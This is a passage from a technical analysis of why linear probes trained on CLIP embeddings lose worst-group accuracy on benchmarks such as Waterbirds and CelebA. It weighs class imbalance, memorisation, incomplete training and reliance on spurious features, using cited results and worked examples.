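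The rise from 44% to 77% doesn't establish that class imbalance causes the drop, because the comparison changes both the weights and the stopping point, and the chart has no early-stopped ERM network. Idrissi and colleagues' well-tuned ERM reached 79.7% without weights, so choosing the right epoch may account for most of the gain. The results at the end of training are also ambiguous, because both class weights and group weights failed there. This suggests that late in training the network fits nearly every image regardless of its weight.

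LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied this failure by training a newer network, ConvNeXt-V2, until its training loss was close to zero. On CelebA, upsampling the rarer class or giving it more weight in the loss raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on blond men, whose few images appear repeatedly in training. Subsampling the more common class avoided the collapse and improved worst-group accuracy.

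On Waterbirds, subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy instead. It shrinks the landbird class to the size of the waterbird class, which cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. In CelebA, subsampling removes images only from the non-blond class, which has no small group. It keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.85% to 2.9%.

The frequency terms predict that any kind of class balancing will somewhat lower accuracy on landbirds on water. Losing images to subsampling probably matters too, because upsampling keeps those images and did better than subsampling on Waterbirds in tests by Idrissi and colleagues. LaBonte and colleagues got the best Waterbirds results by discarding only some of the landbirds and then upsampling the waterbirds.

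*Project-Probe-Aggregate* includes a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings with a correction for class frequencies. Its training removes the directions of the class prompts from the embeddings so that the classifier relies on the background and reveals the rare groups. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, it misclassified 80.4% of the worst group's training images despite the correction. This is weak evidence about ordinary probes, because the classifier had lost much of the information about the bird.

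### Experiments that balance the groups

Zhang and Ré trained linear probes on balanced groups, using the same CLIP embeddings as for their ordinary probes. They based the groups on a first set of predictions, made without training labels, rather than on the true groups. They put correctly and incorrectly predicted images in different groups. For CelebA and Waterbirds, they made the predictions by sorting the embeddings into two clusters. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

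| Benchmark and encoder | Zero-shot | Ordinary probe | Balanced probe, subsampling | Balanced probe, upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 11.9 | 76.9 | 89.6 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1 | 28.3 | 76.3 | 83.7 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 51.3 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7 | 65.9 | 51.9 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10.02, ResNet-50 | 39.1 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10.02, ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 72.5 |

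On CelebA, balancing eliminates the drop with both encoders and lowers average accuracy only slightly. With ResNet-50, the balanced probes have average accuracies of 92.5% and 91.8%, two to three points below the ordinary probe and about ten points above zero-shot CLIP. Whether a probe does better or worse than zero-shot CLIP on blond men can therefore depend on its training data or how those data are weighted.

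This doesn't show whether class or group imbalance was responsible, because giving every group the same number of images also balances the classes. On Waterbirds, balancing greatly improved worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50. With ViT-L/14, where the ordinary probe was already well above zero-shot CLIP, upsampling made no difference and subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy by 14 points. Discarding images is harmful when the training set has only 4,795.

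A cleaner test in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* leaves the data alone and changes the loss. The method trains a linear probe to predict an inferred group instead of a class, and adds an offset to each group's score during training:

loss = −ln softmax(h + τ ln β)_g

Here h holds the scores for all the groups, β holds their shares of the training set, g is the correct group, and τ sets the strength of the offset. This is a form of logit adjustment. The offset accounts for group frequency during training so that the probe's weights don't have to, and the final classifier omits it. The method computes each class's score by summing the weights of that class's groups.

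With ResNet-50 and the same method of inferring groups, the offset raised worst-group accuracy from 29.4% to 91.1% on CelebA, from 54.4% to 84.3% on Waterbirds, and from 86.2% to 90.8% on MetaShift. The two probes differ only in the offset, so the CelebA result is the best evidence that frequencies in the training data can cause a failure this large on CLIP embeddings.

The offset may work mostly by moving the threshold. Summing the group weights also sums the offsets, so in a perfectly fitted probe they would change the final classifier only by one constant per class. With CelebA's true groups, that constant favours "blond" by 1.14 + 3.88 = 5.02. The summed score includes the evidence about hair colour twice, so this corresponds to 2.51 on the usual scale, compared with 1.74 for the class frequencies. In the example with class means at ±1, leaving out the correction would put the threshold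 at 1.25 and accuracy on all blond people at 40%. An important difference from an ordinary probe is that this method separates the groups and then adds up their weights, which tends to cancel the effect of gender.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* also claims that this classifier has the lowest possible error when all groups count equally. The proof has a gap because it adds up the corrected group scores, while the best classifier adds up their exponentials, and the two methods can pick different classes. If one class has group scores of 3 and −3 and another has 1 and 1, the first class has the higher sum of exponentials (20.1 to 5.4), but the second has the higher plain sum (2 to 0). The experimental results don't depend on the proof.

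Group-balanced probes also do well on other facial attributes. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, trained them on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings for 29 CelebA attributes whose frequencies differ between men and women. Worst-group accuracy was above 75% for over 25 of the attributes, and the five most accurate probes had both worst-group and average accuracy above 95%. A linear classifier can therefore usually recognise such attributes in both genders, but finding out how often imbalance causes a drop would require comparing these probes with ordinary and zero-shot classifiers on the same 29 tasks.

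Izmailov and colleagues found the same on embeddings from other networks. They kept the ERM-trained ResNet-50 frozen and refitted only its last, linear layer on a group-balanced part of the validation set (at most 728 images for CelebA). Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from about 44% to 89%. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a linear layer fitted the same way. The refitted layers were trained on new images as well as equal groups, so balancing may not account for all of the gain.

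### Benchmarks where imbalance and the drop do not go together

CIFAR-10.02 is the clearest case of unequal groups without a drop. Group sizes range from 431 to 4,039 images, yet the ordinary probe beats zero-shot CLIP on the worst group with both encoders. This is evidence against the idea that a rare group must lose accuracy, but it is consistent with the frequency terms. The groups are the two sources of the images, and CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of every class. If the other source is also roughly balanced, an image's source barely helps predict its class, so all the terms are near zero. By contrast, the probe does badly on blond men because the label "blond" is less common among men.

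On this benchmark, the balanced probes have worst-group accuracy 2 to 15 points lower than the ordinary ones. But they are balanced across groups inferred from correct and incorrect predictions, not across the two sources, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the sources' sizes.

Class imbalance is also not enough to cause a drop. The class ratio in Waterbirds is the same for every encoder, but the ViT-L/14 probe beats zero-shot CLIP on the worst group. The frequency term matters less when an encoder separates the classes better, because the term stays at 1.20 while the evidence from a typical image grows. If the class means in the example were at ±2, Waterbirds' class shares would move the threshold by 0.30 instead of 0.60.

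CivilComments is even more unbalanced. Idrissi and colleagues count 88.7% of its comments as non-toxic, yet the probe on GPT-Neo embeddings beat zero-shot classification on the worst group. The probe's average accuracy was only 51.2%, so its predictions evidently did not follow the class frequencies. If they had, the probe should have been at least as accurate on average as one that always answers "not toxic".

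MetaShift suggests that a drop can occur with nearly equal classes. Its training set has 783 cats and 1,037 dogs, which gives a class term of 0.28. The ordinary probe still had lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP with both encoders, though each drop amounts to only a few photographs. The group counts are more consistent with the drops than the class counts are. Outdoors, dogs outnumber cats by 635 to 153, which gives a term against cats of 1.42.

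Results on MNLI also suggest that the drop can occur without class imbalance. Its three classes each have about 68,700 examples and differ by fewer than 300, yet Setlur and colleagues still found lower worst-group accuracy for ERM than for zero-shot classification. However, they used different language models for the two methods, so the training data may not explain the difference.

The BAR results are mixed. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports 140 training images for "throwing", the rarest of the six actions, and 528 for "diving". With ResNet-50, the probe lost 19.5 points on "throwing", as we would expect if class imbalance caused the drop. But with ViT-L/14, the probe did better than zero-shot CLIP on "throwing".

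### What moving the threshold would show

A direct test, which needs no new training, would be to add a constant to an ordinary probe's score for "blond" and record the accuracy of all four groups as the constant grows. If the probe's only fault is its threshold, some value of the constant should bring every group up to at least the zero-shot classifier's worst-group accuracy. If the probe also gives lower scores to men, raising the constant to help blond men will eventually make the probe label too many non-blond women as blond.

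The example with separate terms for men and women illustrates a mixed result. The best single constant, 2.51 in log-odds, raises worst-group accuracy from 17% to 62%. With equal groups, worst-group accuracy is 84%. The 45-point gain would be due to the threshold, and the remaining 22 points would require weights that treat the genders alike.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* comes close to such a test by varying the offset strength τ from 0 to 2 with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. Average accuracy fell steadily as τ rose, while worst-group accuracy peaked near τ = 1, where the offset equals the logarithm of the group shares. But each value of τ requires training a new group probe, so the direction of the weights can change along with the threshold. For ordinary probes, the main results in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* and in Zhang and Ré give accuracy at only one threshold.

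A fair test would also adjust the zero-shot classifier's threshold, which its prompts set more or less arbitrarily, and would choose both thresholds using validation images. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men, which is enough to distinguish 29% accuracy from 74% but not to settle a difference of a few percentage points.

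## Is the probe overfitted, or not trained long enough?

The frequency terms describe a probe that has reached its lowest loss and learned patterns that carry over to new images. A real probe may instead overfit by learning peculiarities of individual training images, or its training may stop before the weights reach their best values. Overfitting is unlikely to have caused the CelebA drop, because CelebA has far too many images for a linear probe to memorise. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, incomplete training fits the results better than overfitting does, though this is still a hypothesis.

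### How memorising a few images can hurt the rest of their group

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed the overfitting account in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A model with enough free weights can classify every training image correctly either by learning the core feature and memorising the images in which it is unclear, or by learning the spurious attribute and memorising the images that contradict it, such as waterbirds on land. If few images contradict the spurious attribute, the second solution requires less memorising, and training tends to produce it. But memorising those images doesn't help the model classify new waterbirds on land.

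They tested this in a simulation with 3,000 training examples, each with a label y and a spurious attribute c. Each is either +1 or −1, and the two match in 90% of examples. The model's input is 100 core numbers, each equal to y plus noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious numbers, each equal to c plus noise of variance 1.

Averaging the core numbers leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the average has the wrong sign in 15.9% of examples. The average of the spurious numbers almost always reveals c. A model that relies on the core numbers would therefore have to memorise about 476 examples, while one that relies on the spurious numbers would memorise only the 300 in which y and c disagree.

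The models were logistic regressions on random combinations of these inputs, trained with a loss that weighted all groups equally. The best worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, came from a model too small to fit every example. Very large models levelled off at about 45%, although their average accuracy was higher. Increasing model size no longer lowered worst-group accuracy when the groups were the same size or when noise replaced the spurious signal.

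Real images gave similar results with the same weighting. On CelebA, the narrowest network reached 74.4% accuracy on the worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training images fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, logistic regression on random features computed from a frozen ResNet-18's output reached 73.4% with 90 features, but at best 57.6% with enough features to fit every training image. The large models did worst on blond men and on waterbirds on land, although they classified all the training images in those groups correctly.

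Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of the account for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. If some weights classify every training example correctly, training without a penalty converges to the direction of the shortest weight vector w that gives each example a margin of at least 1. The classifier can memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to w. When N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the addition changes the score of one example and hardly affects the others. It also makes w longer. For suitable constants γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃, the squared lengths satisfy

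- using the spurious feature but not the core feature: ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min / σ² for at least one such w
- using the core feature but not the spurious feature: ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ · n / σ² for every such w

Here n is the number of training examples, n_min is the number that contradict the spurious correlation, and σ² is the noise scale. When n_min is a small enough fraction of n, the shortest w relies on the spurious feature. Its worst-group error is then at least two thirds, by the theorem.

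The theorem applies only when at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the spurious correlation, compared with 19 of every 20 on Waterbirds. It shows that memorisation can cause this kind of failure, but not that it does so on either benchmark.

### Ordinary training fails at every model size

All these results come from training that weights the groups equally, whereas the CLIP probes that lose accuracy on blond men use ordinary ERM. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated the image experiments with ERM, worst-group accuracy was low at every model size, even for models too small to memorise their training images. It stayed below 50% on CelebA and was about 56% on Waterbirds. A stronger penalty on the model's weights didn't help either, although it should have if overfitting had been the main problem.

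Memorisation therefore explains why large models lose the benefit of group weighting. ERM can do badly on rare groups even without memorisation, because it minimises average loss and rare groups contribute little to that average.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) points out the same limit of the earlier work and analyses ERM instead. It proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, which implies that such reliance can improve predictions on new data from the same distribution, whereas overfitting usually makes them worse. The CelebA probe looks more like a case of spurious reliance than of overfitting, because its average accuracy on new images was well above zero-shot CLIP's.

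### Images per dimension

How much a linear probe can memorise depends on how many dimensions the embedding has. CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings have 1,024 dimensions and ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768. The last two rows of the table repeat Zhang and Ré's main results for the change in worst-group accuracy from zero-shot to probe.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 |
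| Images in the rarest group | 56 | 1,387 |
| Images per dimension, ResNet-50 | 4.7 | 159 |
| Images per dimension, ViT-L/14 | 6.2 | 212 |
| Change in worst-group accuracy, ResNet-50 | −28.7 | −62.1 |
| Change in worst-group accuracy, ViT-L/14 | +40.2 | −33.8 |

If memorisation caused the drop, Waterbirds should have the larger drop, since it has far fewer images per dimension. Its drop is smaller with both encoders.

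Holstege and colleagues ran a related simulation with 1,000 training examples. As they added noise dimensions, an ordinary probe used them to fit the roughly 10% of examples whose labels contradict the spurious attribute. For whitened data, they add that fitting the labels through noise becomes very unlikely when there are fewer noise dimensions than examples. With ResNet-50, both benchmarks have fewer dimensions than training images, at 0.21 per image for Waterbirds and 0.006 for CelebA.

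A rough calculation shows why CelebA is so hard to memorise. Suppose that the noise in each embedding is a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and that a probe memorises K images by adding α times each one's noise vector to its weights. Each memorised image gains about α from its own vector. Every image also gets a random change from the other vectors, with a standard deviation of about

α · √(K/d)

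On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, 240 images are exceptions to the background rule, so the random change is about 0.48α. The probe could memorise these images, but it would fit the others somewhat less well. For CelebA's 1,387 blond men, the random change is 1.16α, which is larger than the correction itself. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which probably makes memorising even harder.

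CelebA's duplicate faces with contradictory "blond" labels also make the training set harder to fit. To fit both labels of such a pair, a linear probe would have to rely on tiny differences between two nearly identical embeddings.

Overfitting could still affect blond men more than everyone else. Under a standard statistical approximation, a fitted model's average log loss is about d/n higher on new data than on its training data, where d is the number of free weights and n is the number of training examples. For CelebA with ResNet-50, this difference is only 0.006. If all of it came from blond men, their average loss would be 1,024/1,387 = 0.74 higher on new images, and the probe's typical probability of "blond" would be about twice as high for training images of blond men as for new ones. Even then, the probe would be far from memorising the training images. The approximation requires many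 more examples than weights, so it is unreliable for Waterbirds.

### Signs that the probes did not memorise

The most direct test would be to measure the probe's accuracy on training images from the rare group. If the probe has memorised these images, it should classify nearly all of them correctly while failing on new ones. Zhang and Ré report only test accuracies for the probe, but three other results are relevant.

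*Project-Probe-Aggregate* comes closest to testing this directly. To find rare groups, it trains a linear classifier on embeddings with the class-prompt directions removed. With ResNet-50, this classifier misclassified 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land in its own training set, so it had not memorised most of them, even though it could use all the other directions to do so. An ordinary probe keeps the class-prompt directions and might behave differently.

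Sagawa and colleagues note that if a probe can fit every training image and trains long enough, it converges to the same classifier whether or not the loss weights the groups. On CelebA, balancing the groups by upsampling greatly raised worst-group accuracy with both encoders, so those probes had not converged in this way. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, upsampling left worst-group accuracy unchanged, as the memorisation account would predict, but average accuracy fell by 1.5 points, so the probes trained with and without upsampling were different classifiers.

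Zhang and Ré selected probes by worst-group validation accuracy, which also makes late overfitting a less likely explanation. If a probe had first learned to recognise blond men and then lost that ability, they should have selected the earlier version. This method doesn't protect against training that is too short or too slow, because there would be no better version to select.

### Did the Waterbirds probe stop short?

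Zhang and Ré trained their probes by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of images. They tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and list 0.001 as the best for all nine benchmarks. Since that was the highest rate they tried, an even higher one might have done better.

With batches of 128 images, 100 epochs on Waterbirds are about 3,800 updates. The CelebA probe trained for only 50 epochs, but its training set is much larger, so it had about 63,600 updates. The probes used a momentum of 0.9, which makes the total effect of each update about ten times larger. Weight decay can't have limited the weights' growth much, because at the listed value of 0.00005 it would shrink them by about 0.2% over the Waterbirds run and 3% over the CelebA run.

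Whether 3,800 updates are enough depends on the length of the embeddings. Suppose that each embedding has length 1 and the weights start at zero. The gradient for one class's weights can't be longer than the average error in the predicted probabilities, which starts at 0.5 and falls as the probe improves. After 3,800 updates, each weight vector could therefore have a length of at most about

0.001 × 10 × 3,800 × 0.5 = 19

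For comparison, the zero-shot classifier with CLIP's default temperature of 0.01 has weight vectors of length 100. The same calculation gives 318 for CelebA. Length alone doesn't change which class is predicted. But if all the embeddings are similar, a probe with short weights can't confidently classify examples from both classes, and its loss stays well above the minimum.

The probes may have received longer embeddings than the zero-shot classifier did. In Zhang and Ré's formulas, the zero-shot classifier uses the normalised embedding and the probe uses the original one. Multiplying the length of every embedding by k makes training about k² times as fast, because each gradient is k times as long and each change in the weights has k times the effect. If ResNet-50's embeddings are shorter than ViT-L/14's, the same settings could be adequate for ViT-L/14 and too slow for ResNet-50. The paper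 doesn't give the lengths.

Incomplete training would also produce a particular kind of error. If the weights start at zero, the first full-batch update gives an image u a score for "waterbird" proportional to

π₁ μ₁ · u − π₀ μ₀ · u

where π₁ and π₀ are the class shares and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean embeddings of waterbirds and landbirds. If the two means are similar, the class shares decide the sign. Landbirds make up 77% of the training set, so the probe starts by calling every bird a landbird and must then learn to recognise waterbirds. If training stopped too soon, it would still miss many of them, even on water.

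The published averages are consistent with overfitting or too little training. The ResNet-50 probe has 6.5% average error on Waterbirds. Waterbirds on land account for 1.1 points of that, and landbirds on water for at most 3.5, because their accuracy can't be lower than the worst group's. At least 1.9 points must therefore come from birds on their usual backgrounds, which a probe that used only the background would classify correctly.

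If the probe got nearly all landbirds right, it must have missed about a quarter of the waterbirds on water. If it relied mostly on the background, it would instead have missed most of the landbirds on water. We would need the accuracies for all four groups to tell these cases apart, but the published results include only the lowest and the average.

The 7.9% also looks like a poor fit compared with other linear classifiers. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM logistic regressions on random features of a frozen ResNet-18 and got about 56% worst-group accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because random features make a classifier more flexible than a plain probe. Dehdashtian and colleagues got 13.2% when they reran the probe, but they followed Zhang and Ré's experimental settings, so their result doesn't rule out a training problem.

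Holstege and colleagues required all their benchmark probes to converge, but they used embeddings from networks already fine-tuned on the same tasks, not from CLIP. Whitening still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, so even a fully trained probe can have considerable room for improvement. They also cite earlier work showing that gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, so stopping early would do more harm if the embeddings vary less with bird type than with background. One could test the hypothesis on CLIP by training the ResNet-50 probe until its loss stops falling and checking whether worst-group accuracy rises.

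### A larger model and one with no training

The adapter in the same paper is a useful comparison because Zhang and Ré list the same optimiser settings and number of epochs for it as for the probe. With ResNet-50, the adapter has 263,424 trainable weights, while a two-class probe has 2,048, so the adapter has much more capacity to memorise. The table lists worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

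| Encoder and benchmark | Linear probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 7.9 / 93.5 | 60.8 / 96.0 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 11.9 / 94.7 | 36.1 / 94.2 |
| ResNet-50, Living-17 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 70.7 / 94.0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10.02 | 51.3 / 77.7 | 68.8 / 86.0 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 65.9 / 97.6 | 78.4 / 97.8 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 28.3 / 94.7 | 36.7 / 94.2 |
| ViT-L/14, Living-17 | 84.0 / 98.6 | 82.7 / 98.2 |
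| ViT-L/14, CIFAR-10.02 | 87.5 / 96.1 | 87.0 / 96.9 |

With ResNet-50, the adapter is 52.9 points more accurate than the probe on the worst group of Waterbirds, though it is the larger model and should do worse if overfitting caused the probe's drop. The averages suggest that the problem is specific to ResNet-50. With that encoder, the probe's average accuracy is 2.5 to 8.3 points below the adapter's on every benchmark except CelebA. With ViT-L/14, the two averages are within a point of each other on every benchmark.

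Slow training could explain this pattern, but so could the adapter's design. Unlike a probe, the adapter can learn a curved boundary between classes, which may matter more for ResNet-50 embeddings. It also normalises its hidden layer and uses the zero-shot text embeddings as its output weights. Dividing its scores by a temperature of 0.01 multiplies them by 100, which makes its gradients much larger at the same learning rate. The number of updates can't fully explain the pattern, because the ResNet-50 probe on CIFAR-10.02 had about 35,000 updates and was still 8.3 points behind on average.

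Zhang and Ré also tested nearest-neighbour lookup, which gives each test image the class of the most similar training image. It has no training that could stop too soon, and it is also the perfect memoriser, since it stores every training image with its label. With ResNet-50 it had these accuracies:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6 / 92.2 | 7.9 / 93.5 | 39.9 / 93.9 |
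| CelebA | 74.0 / 81.9 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 19.4 / 91.1 |
| Living-17 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 64.0 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1 / 69.9 | 51.3 / 77.7 | 51.5 / 75.4 |

On Waterbirds, nearest-neighbour lookup beats the probe by 32 points on the worst group and is slightly better on average, which is more evidence that the probe made poor use of these embeddings. On CelebA, lookup has almost the same problem as the probe. Its worst-group accuracy is 19.4%, so only 35 of the 180 blond men had a nearest neighbour labelled "blond". (The worst group must be blond men, because accuracy that low on any other group would pull the average below 91.1%.) Incomplete training can't be the only cause of the CelebA drop, because lookup involves no training and shows it too.

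A simple explanation is that non-blond men outnumber blond men 48 to 1 in the training set, so a blond man's nearest neighbour is likely to be a non-blond man unless the similarity depends heavily on hair colour.

Training details may still explain part of the CelebA drop, since the ViT-L/14 probe from Setlur and colleagues had much higher worst-group accuracy than the one in the main comparison.

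### Starting from the zero-shot weights

A probe can start from the zero-shot classifier's weights instead of random ones or zeros. The choice should make little difference to a fully trained linear probe, because cross-entropy loss is convex in the weights and training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training the same probe from two starting points would therefore be another test for incomplete training. If the accuracies differ, at least one of the runs probably stopped early.

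Starting a probe from the zero-shot classifier doesn't always prevent a drop in accuracy. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, the probes that started this way still ended below zero-shot CLIP on MetaShift, by only a few photographs, and on BAR with ResNet-50, where the drop was clearer.

For CelebA, CoOp gives indirect evidence, because its training also starts from the zero-shot prompts. With ResNet-50, its worst-group accuracy ended 20 points below that of the zero-shot classifier in the same paper. Too little training is hard to reconcile with this drop, since ERM can apparently move a classifier away from a solution that is better for rare groups even when training starts there.

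### Very small training sets

If small samples caused the drop, it should be largest for probes trained on only a few images. Zhang and Ré measured worst-group accuracy on smaller versions of Waterbirds with the same group proportions, but only for their contrastive adapter. With 100 training images, including one from the smallest group, the adapter was still 20.8 points above zero-shot CLIP. Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that trains a whole ResNet-50, was 17.6 points below zero-shot CLIP with the same number of images. These two figures imply a difference of 38.4 points, not the 42.6 the paper reports, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

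The adapter has thousands of weights for each of those 100 images, so having few images doesn't by itself push a classifier's worst-group accuracy below that of zero-shot CLIP. But the adapter is helped by training that pulls images of the same class together and repeats images that zero-shot CLIP got wrong, and an ordinary probe's training does neither.

Few-shot studies of CLIP train a classifier on only a handful of images per class. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) criticises earlier methods for assuming a large validation set and tuning their settings separately for each task. A classifier tuned that way has used far more labelled images than its training set contains. If the validation images also have group labels, tuning on them could raise worst-group accuracy even more than average accuracy.

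Few-shot training sets are smaller and usually contain equal numbers from each class, which removes class imbalance but not group imbalance. A random draw of 16 blond people from CelebA's training set would include about one man on average, and 39% of such draws would include none.

A better test would be to train ordinary probes to convergence on increasingly large subsets of CelebA, keeping each group's share fixed. If memorisation matters, accuracy on blond men should rise as the subset grows, and the gap between training and test accuracy should close. If the group shares are the main cause, accuracy on blond men should level off well below the zero-shot result.

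## Does the probe rely more on background and gender than the zero-shot classifier does?

The answer appears to depend on the task, and nobody seems to have measured it directly on CLIP. In theory, ordinary training gives a spurious attribute heavy weight when the core feature is hard to read from the embedding, even with balanced classes and unlimited data. On one gender-recognition task, the probe seems to rely on the background much more than zero-shot CLIP does. On Waterbirds, the two seem to rely on it about equally. On CelebA, the probe clearly uses gender, but there is no matching test of the zero-shot classifier.

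### Separating reliance from the threshold

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probe relies more on background and gender than the zero-shot classifier does, because accuracy also depends on the classifier's threshold. On CelebA with ResNet-50, Zhang and Ré's probe got 11.9% of blond men right and at least 63% of blond women. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the average score for women is at least 1.5 standard deviations higher than for men. A classifier with a gap of 1.5 standard deviations and a threshold low enough to get 74% of the men right would get 98% of the women right. Zero-shot CLIP got at least 74% of both groups right, so it could have the same gap as the probe but a lower threshold.

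A better measure uses only the direction of the weights. Let w be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, which for the zero-shot classifier are the prompt embeddings. For CelebA, let δ_core be the mean embedding of blond people minus that of non-blond people, computed separately for men and women and then averaged. Let δ_spur be the mean for women minus the mean for men, computed within each hair colour and averaged. The reliance ratio is

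R(w) = (w · δ_spur) / (w · δ_core)

If R is 1, changing gender moves the average score as much as changing hair colour does. Moving the threshold or lengthening w doesn't affect R. The claim that the probe relies more on gender means that its R is larger than the zero-shot classifier's. Computing R for both would take only four mean embeddings and two weight vectors.

### An example with equal classes and unlimited data

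Suppose that the class y is +1 or −1 equally often, and that the spurious attribute a equals y in 95% of cases. The classifier receives two numbers. The core feature is y plus noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature is a plus noise of variance 0.1. Fitting y by least squares with weight β on the core feature and γ on the spurious one means solving

2β + 0.9γ = 1
0.9β + 1.1γ = 0.9

The 2 and the 1.1 are the variances of the two features, and the 0.9 on the left is their covariance. The right-hand sides are each feature's covariance with y. The solution is β = 0.21 and γ = 0.65.

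Real probes use cross-entropy instead of least squares, so the table gives both. The cross-entropy weights are numerical approximations. In this example, R equals γ/β.

| Classifier | R | Average accuracy | Groups with a = y | Groups with a ≠ y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Least squares (0.21 and 0.65) | 3.1 | 95.2% | 99.8% | 6.7% |
| Cross-entropy (2.0 and 2.8) | 1.4 | 95.5% | 98.7% | 34% |

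Both fitted classifiers have average accuracy 11 points higher than the core feature alone, but they are less accurate on the minority groups. Neither class imbalance nor memorisation contributes to this. The drop is larger with least squares, but minority-group accuracy still falls by 50 points with cross-entropy.

The example needs unequal groups, because γ would be zero if a matched y only half the time. This explanation and the group-frequency terms describe the same effect. If the spurious feature had no noise, the best weight on it would be ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which is half the difference between the Waterbirds frequency terms for land and water backgrounds. A linear probe applies those terms by giving weight to the background.

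How much harm this does depends on how well the embedding reveals the core feature. Write the accuracy of the core feature alone as Φ(d), where Φ(d) is the share of a standard normal distribution below d. If the classifier can read the spurious attribute without error, minimising cross-entropy gives the minority groups an accuracy of

Φ(d − 1.47/d)

When the core feature alone is 75% accurate, accuracy on the minority groups is 7%. It rises to 32% when the core feature is 84% accurate, and to 90% when it is 98% accurate. This would help explain why probes on better encoders lose less accuracy on minority groups.

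Training moves R towards the value that minimises average loss. Whether this raises or lowers R depends on its value for the zero-shot classifier, so the example doesn't show which will happen. If the prompts already give the background more weight than the loss-minimising value, the trained probe will rely on the background less than the zero-shot classifier does.

### Removing the class directions

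*Project-Probe-Aggregate* contains a related proof about its biased classifier, which trains without the directions of the class prompts. The proof, for linear regression, shows how removing those directions changes the weight on a spurious feature s. If γ is the weight before the removal, the weight afterwards is

γ′ = γ + (r_s · r_o) / (r_s · r_s)

Here r_o is what the removed core features contributed to the prediction and r_s is the spurious feature, each after subtracting everything the remaining core features can predict linearly. The spurious weight γ rises only if r_s · r_o is positive, which means that the spurious feature still correlates positively with the lost contribution after this subtraction. If the remaining core features can fully replace what was removed, γ doesn't change.

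In the two-feature example, removing the core feature entirely raises γ from 0.65 to 0.82. This matches the increase given by the formula, 0.21 × 0.9/1.1 = 0.17.

The method's results on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 are consistent with the proof. Of the training images that the biased classifier placed in its suspected minority groups, 44.3% were waterbirds on land, compared with 24.1% for a method that relies on the errors of an ordinarily trained model. But an ordinary probe keeps the class directions, so the proof doesn't imply that it relies more on the background than zero-shot CLIP does. The proof does suggest that when an encoder represents the core feature poorly, a classifier shifts some of that feature's weight to a correlated attribute.

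### A preference for high-variance directions

Regularisation can increase a probe's reliance on a spurious attribute. A common penalty, the squared length of the weight vector, keeps the weights small. Holstege and colleagues show that this penalty favours directions in which the embeddings vary a lot.

To see why, centre the embeddings and describe them along the principal directions of their covariance matrix, where direction k has variance λ_k. Whitening divides each coordinate by √λ_k, so that all directions have variance 1. If v_k is the classifier's weight on the whitened coordinate, the penalty on the original weights equals

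‖w‖² = Σ v_k² / λ_k

A direction with variance 25 incurs one twenty-fifth of the penalty of a direction with variance 1 for the same effect on the scores. If the background varies more than the bird does, using the background therefore incurs a smaller penalty than using the bird. Training without a penalty is also biased towards high-variance directions when a linear classifier can fit every training label, because it then converges to the shortest w that fits them with a fixed margin (the max-margin classifier). After whitening, the same effect on the scores incurs the same penalty in every direction.

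In their simulation, Holstege and colleagues multiplied the spurious feature by 5, which multiplied its variance by 25. Their proof about whitening, which covers the case where noise dimensions outnumber examples, implies that with the simulation's settings the max-margin classifier approaches a weight of 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the enlarged spurious feature.

These limits equal the least-squares weights for the two features. Whitening works well in the simulation because the core feature has a noise variance of only 0.01, so least squares gives the spurious feature little weight. In the earlier example, where the core feature is much noisier, whitening would leave the least-squares predictions unchanged, with 6.7% accuracy for the minority groups. Whitening removes the bias toward features with large variance but not the bias toward whichever feature predicts the label more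 reliably.

On real images, whitening improved on no preprocessing by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, the text benchmark with negation words. The image probes weighted the two classes equally, so class imbalance can't explain the gain.

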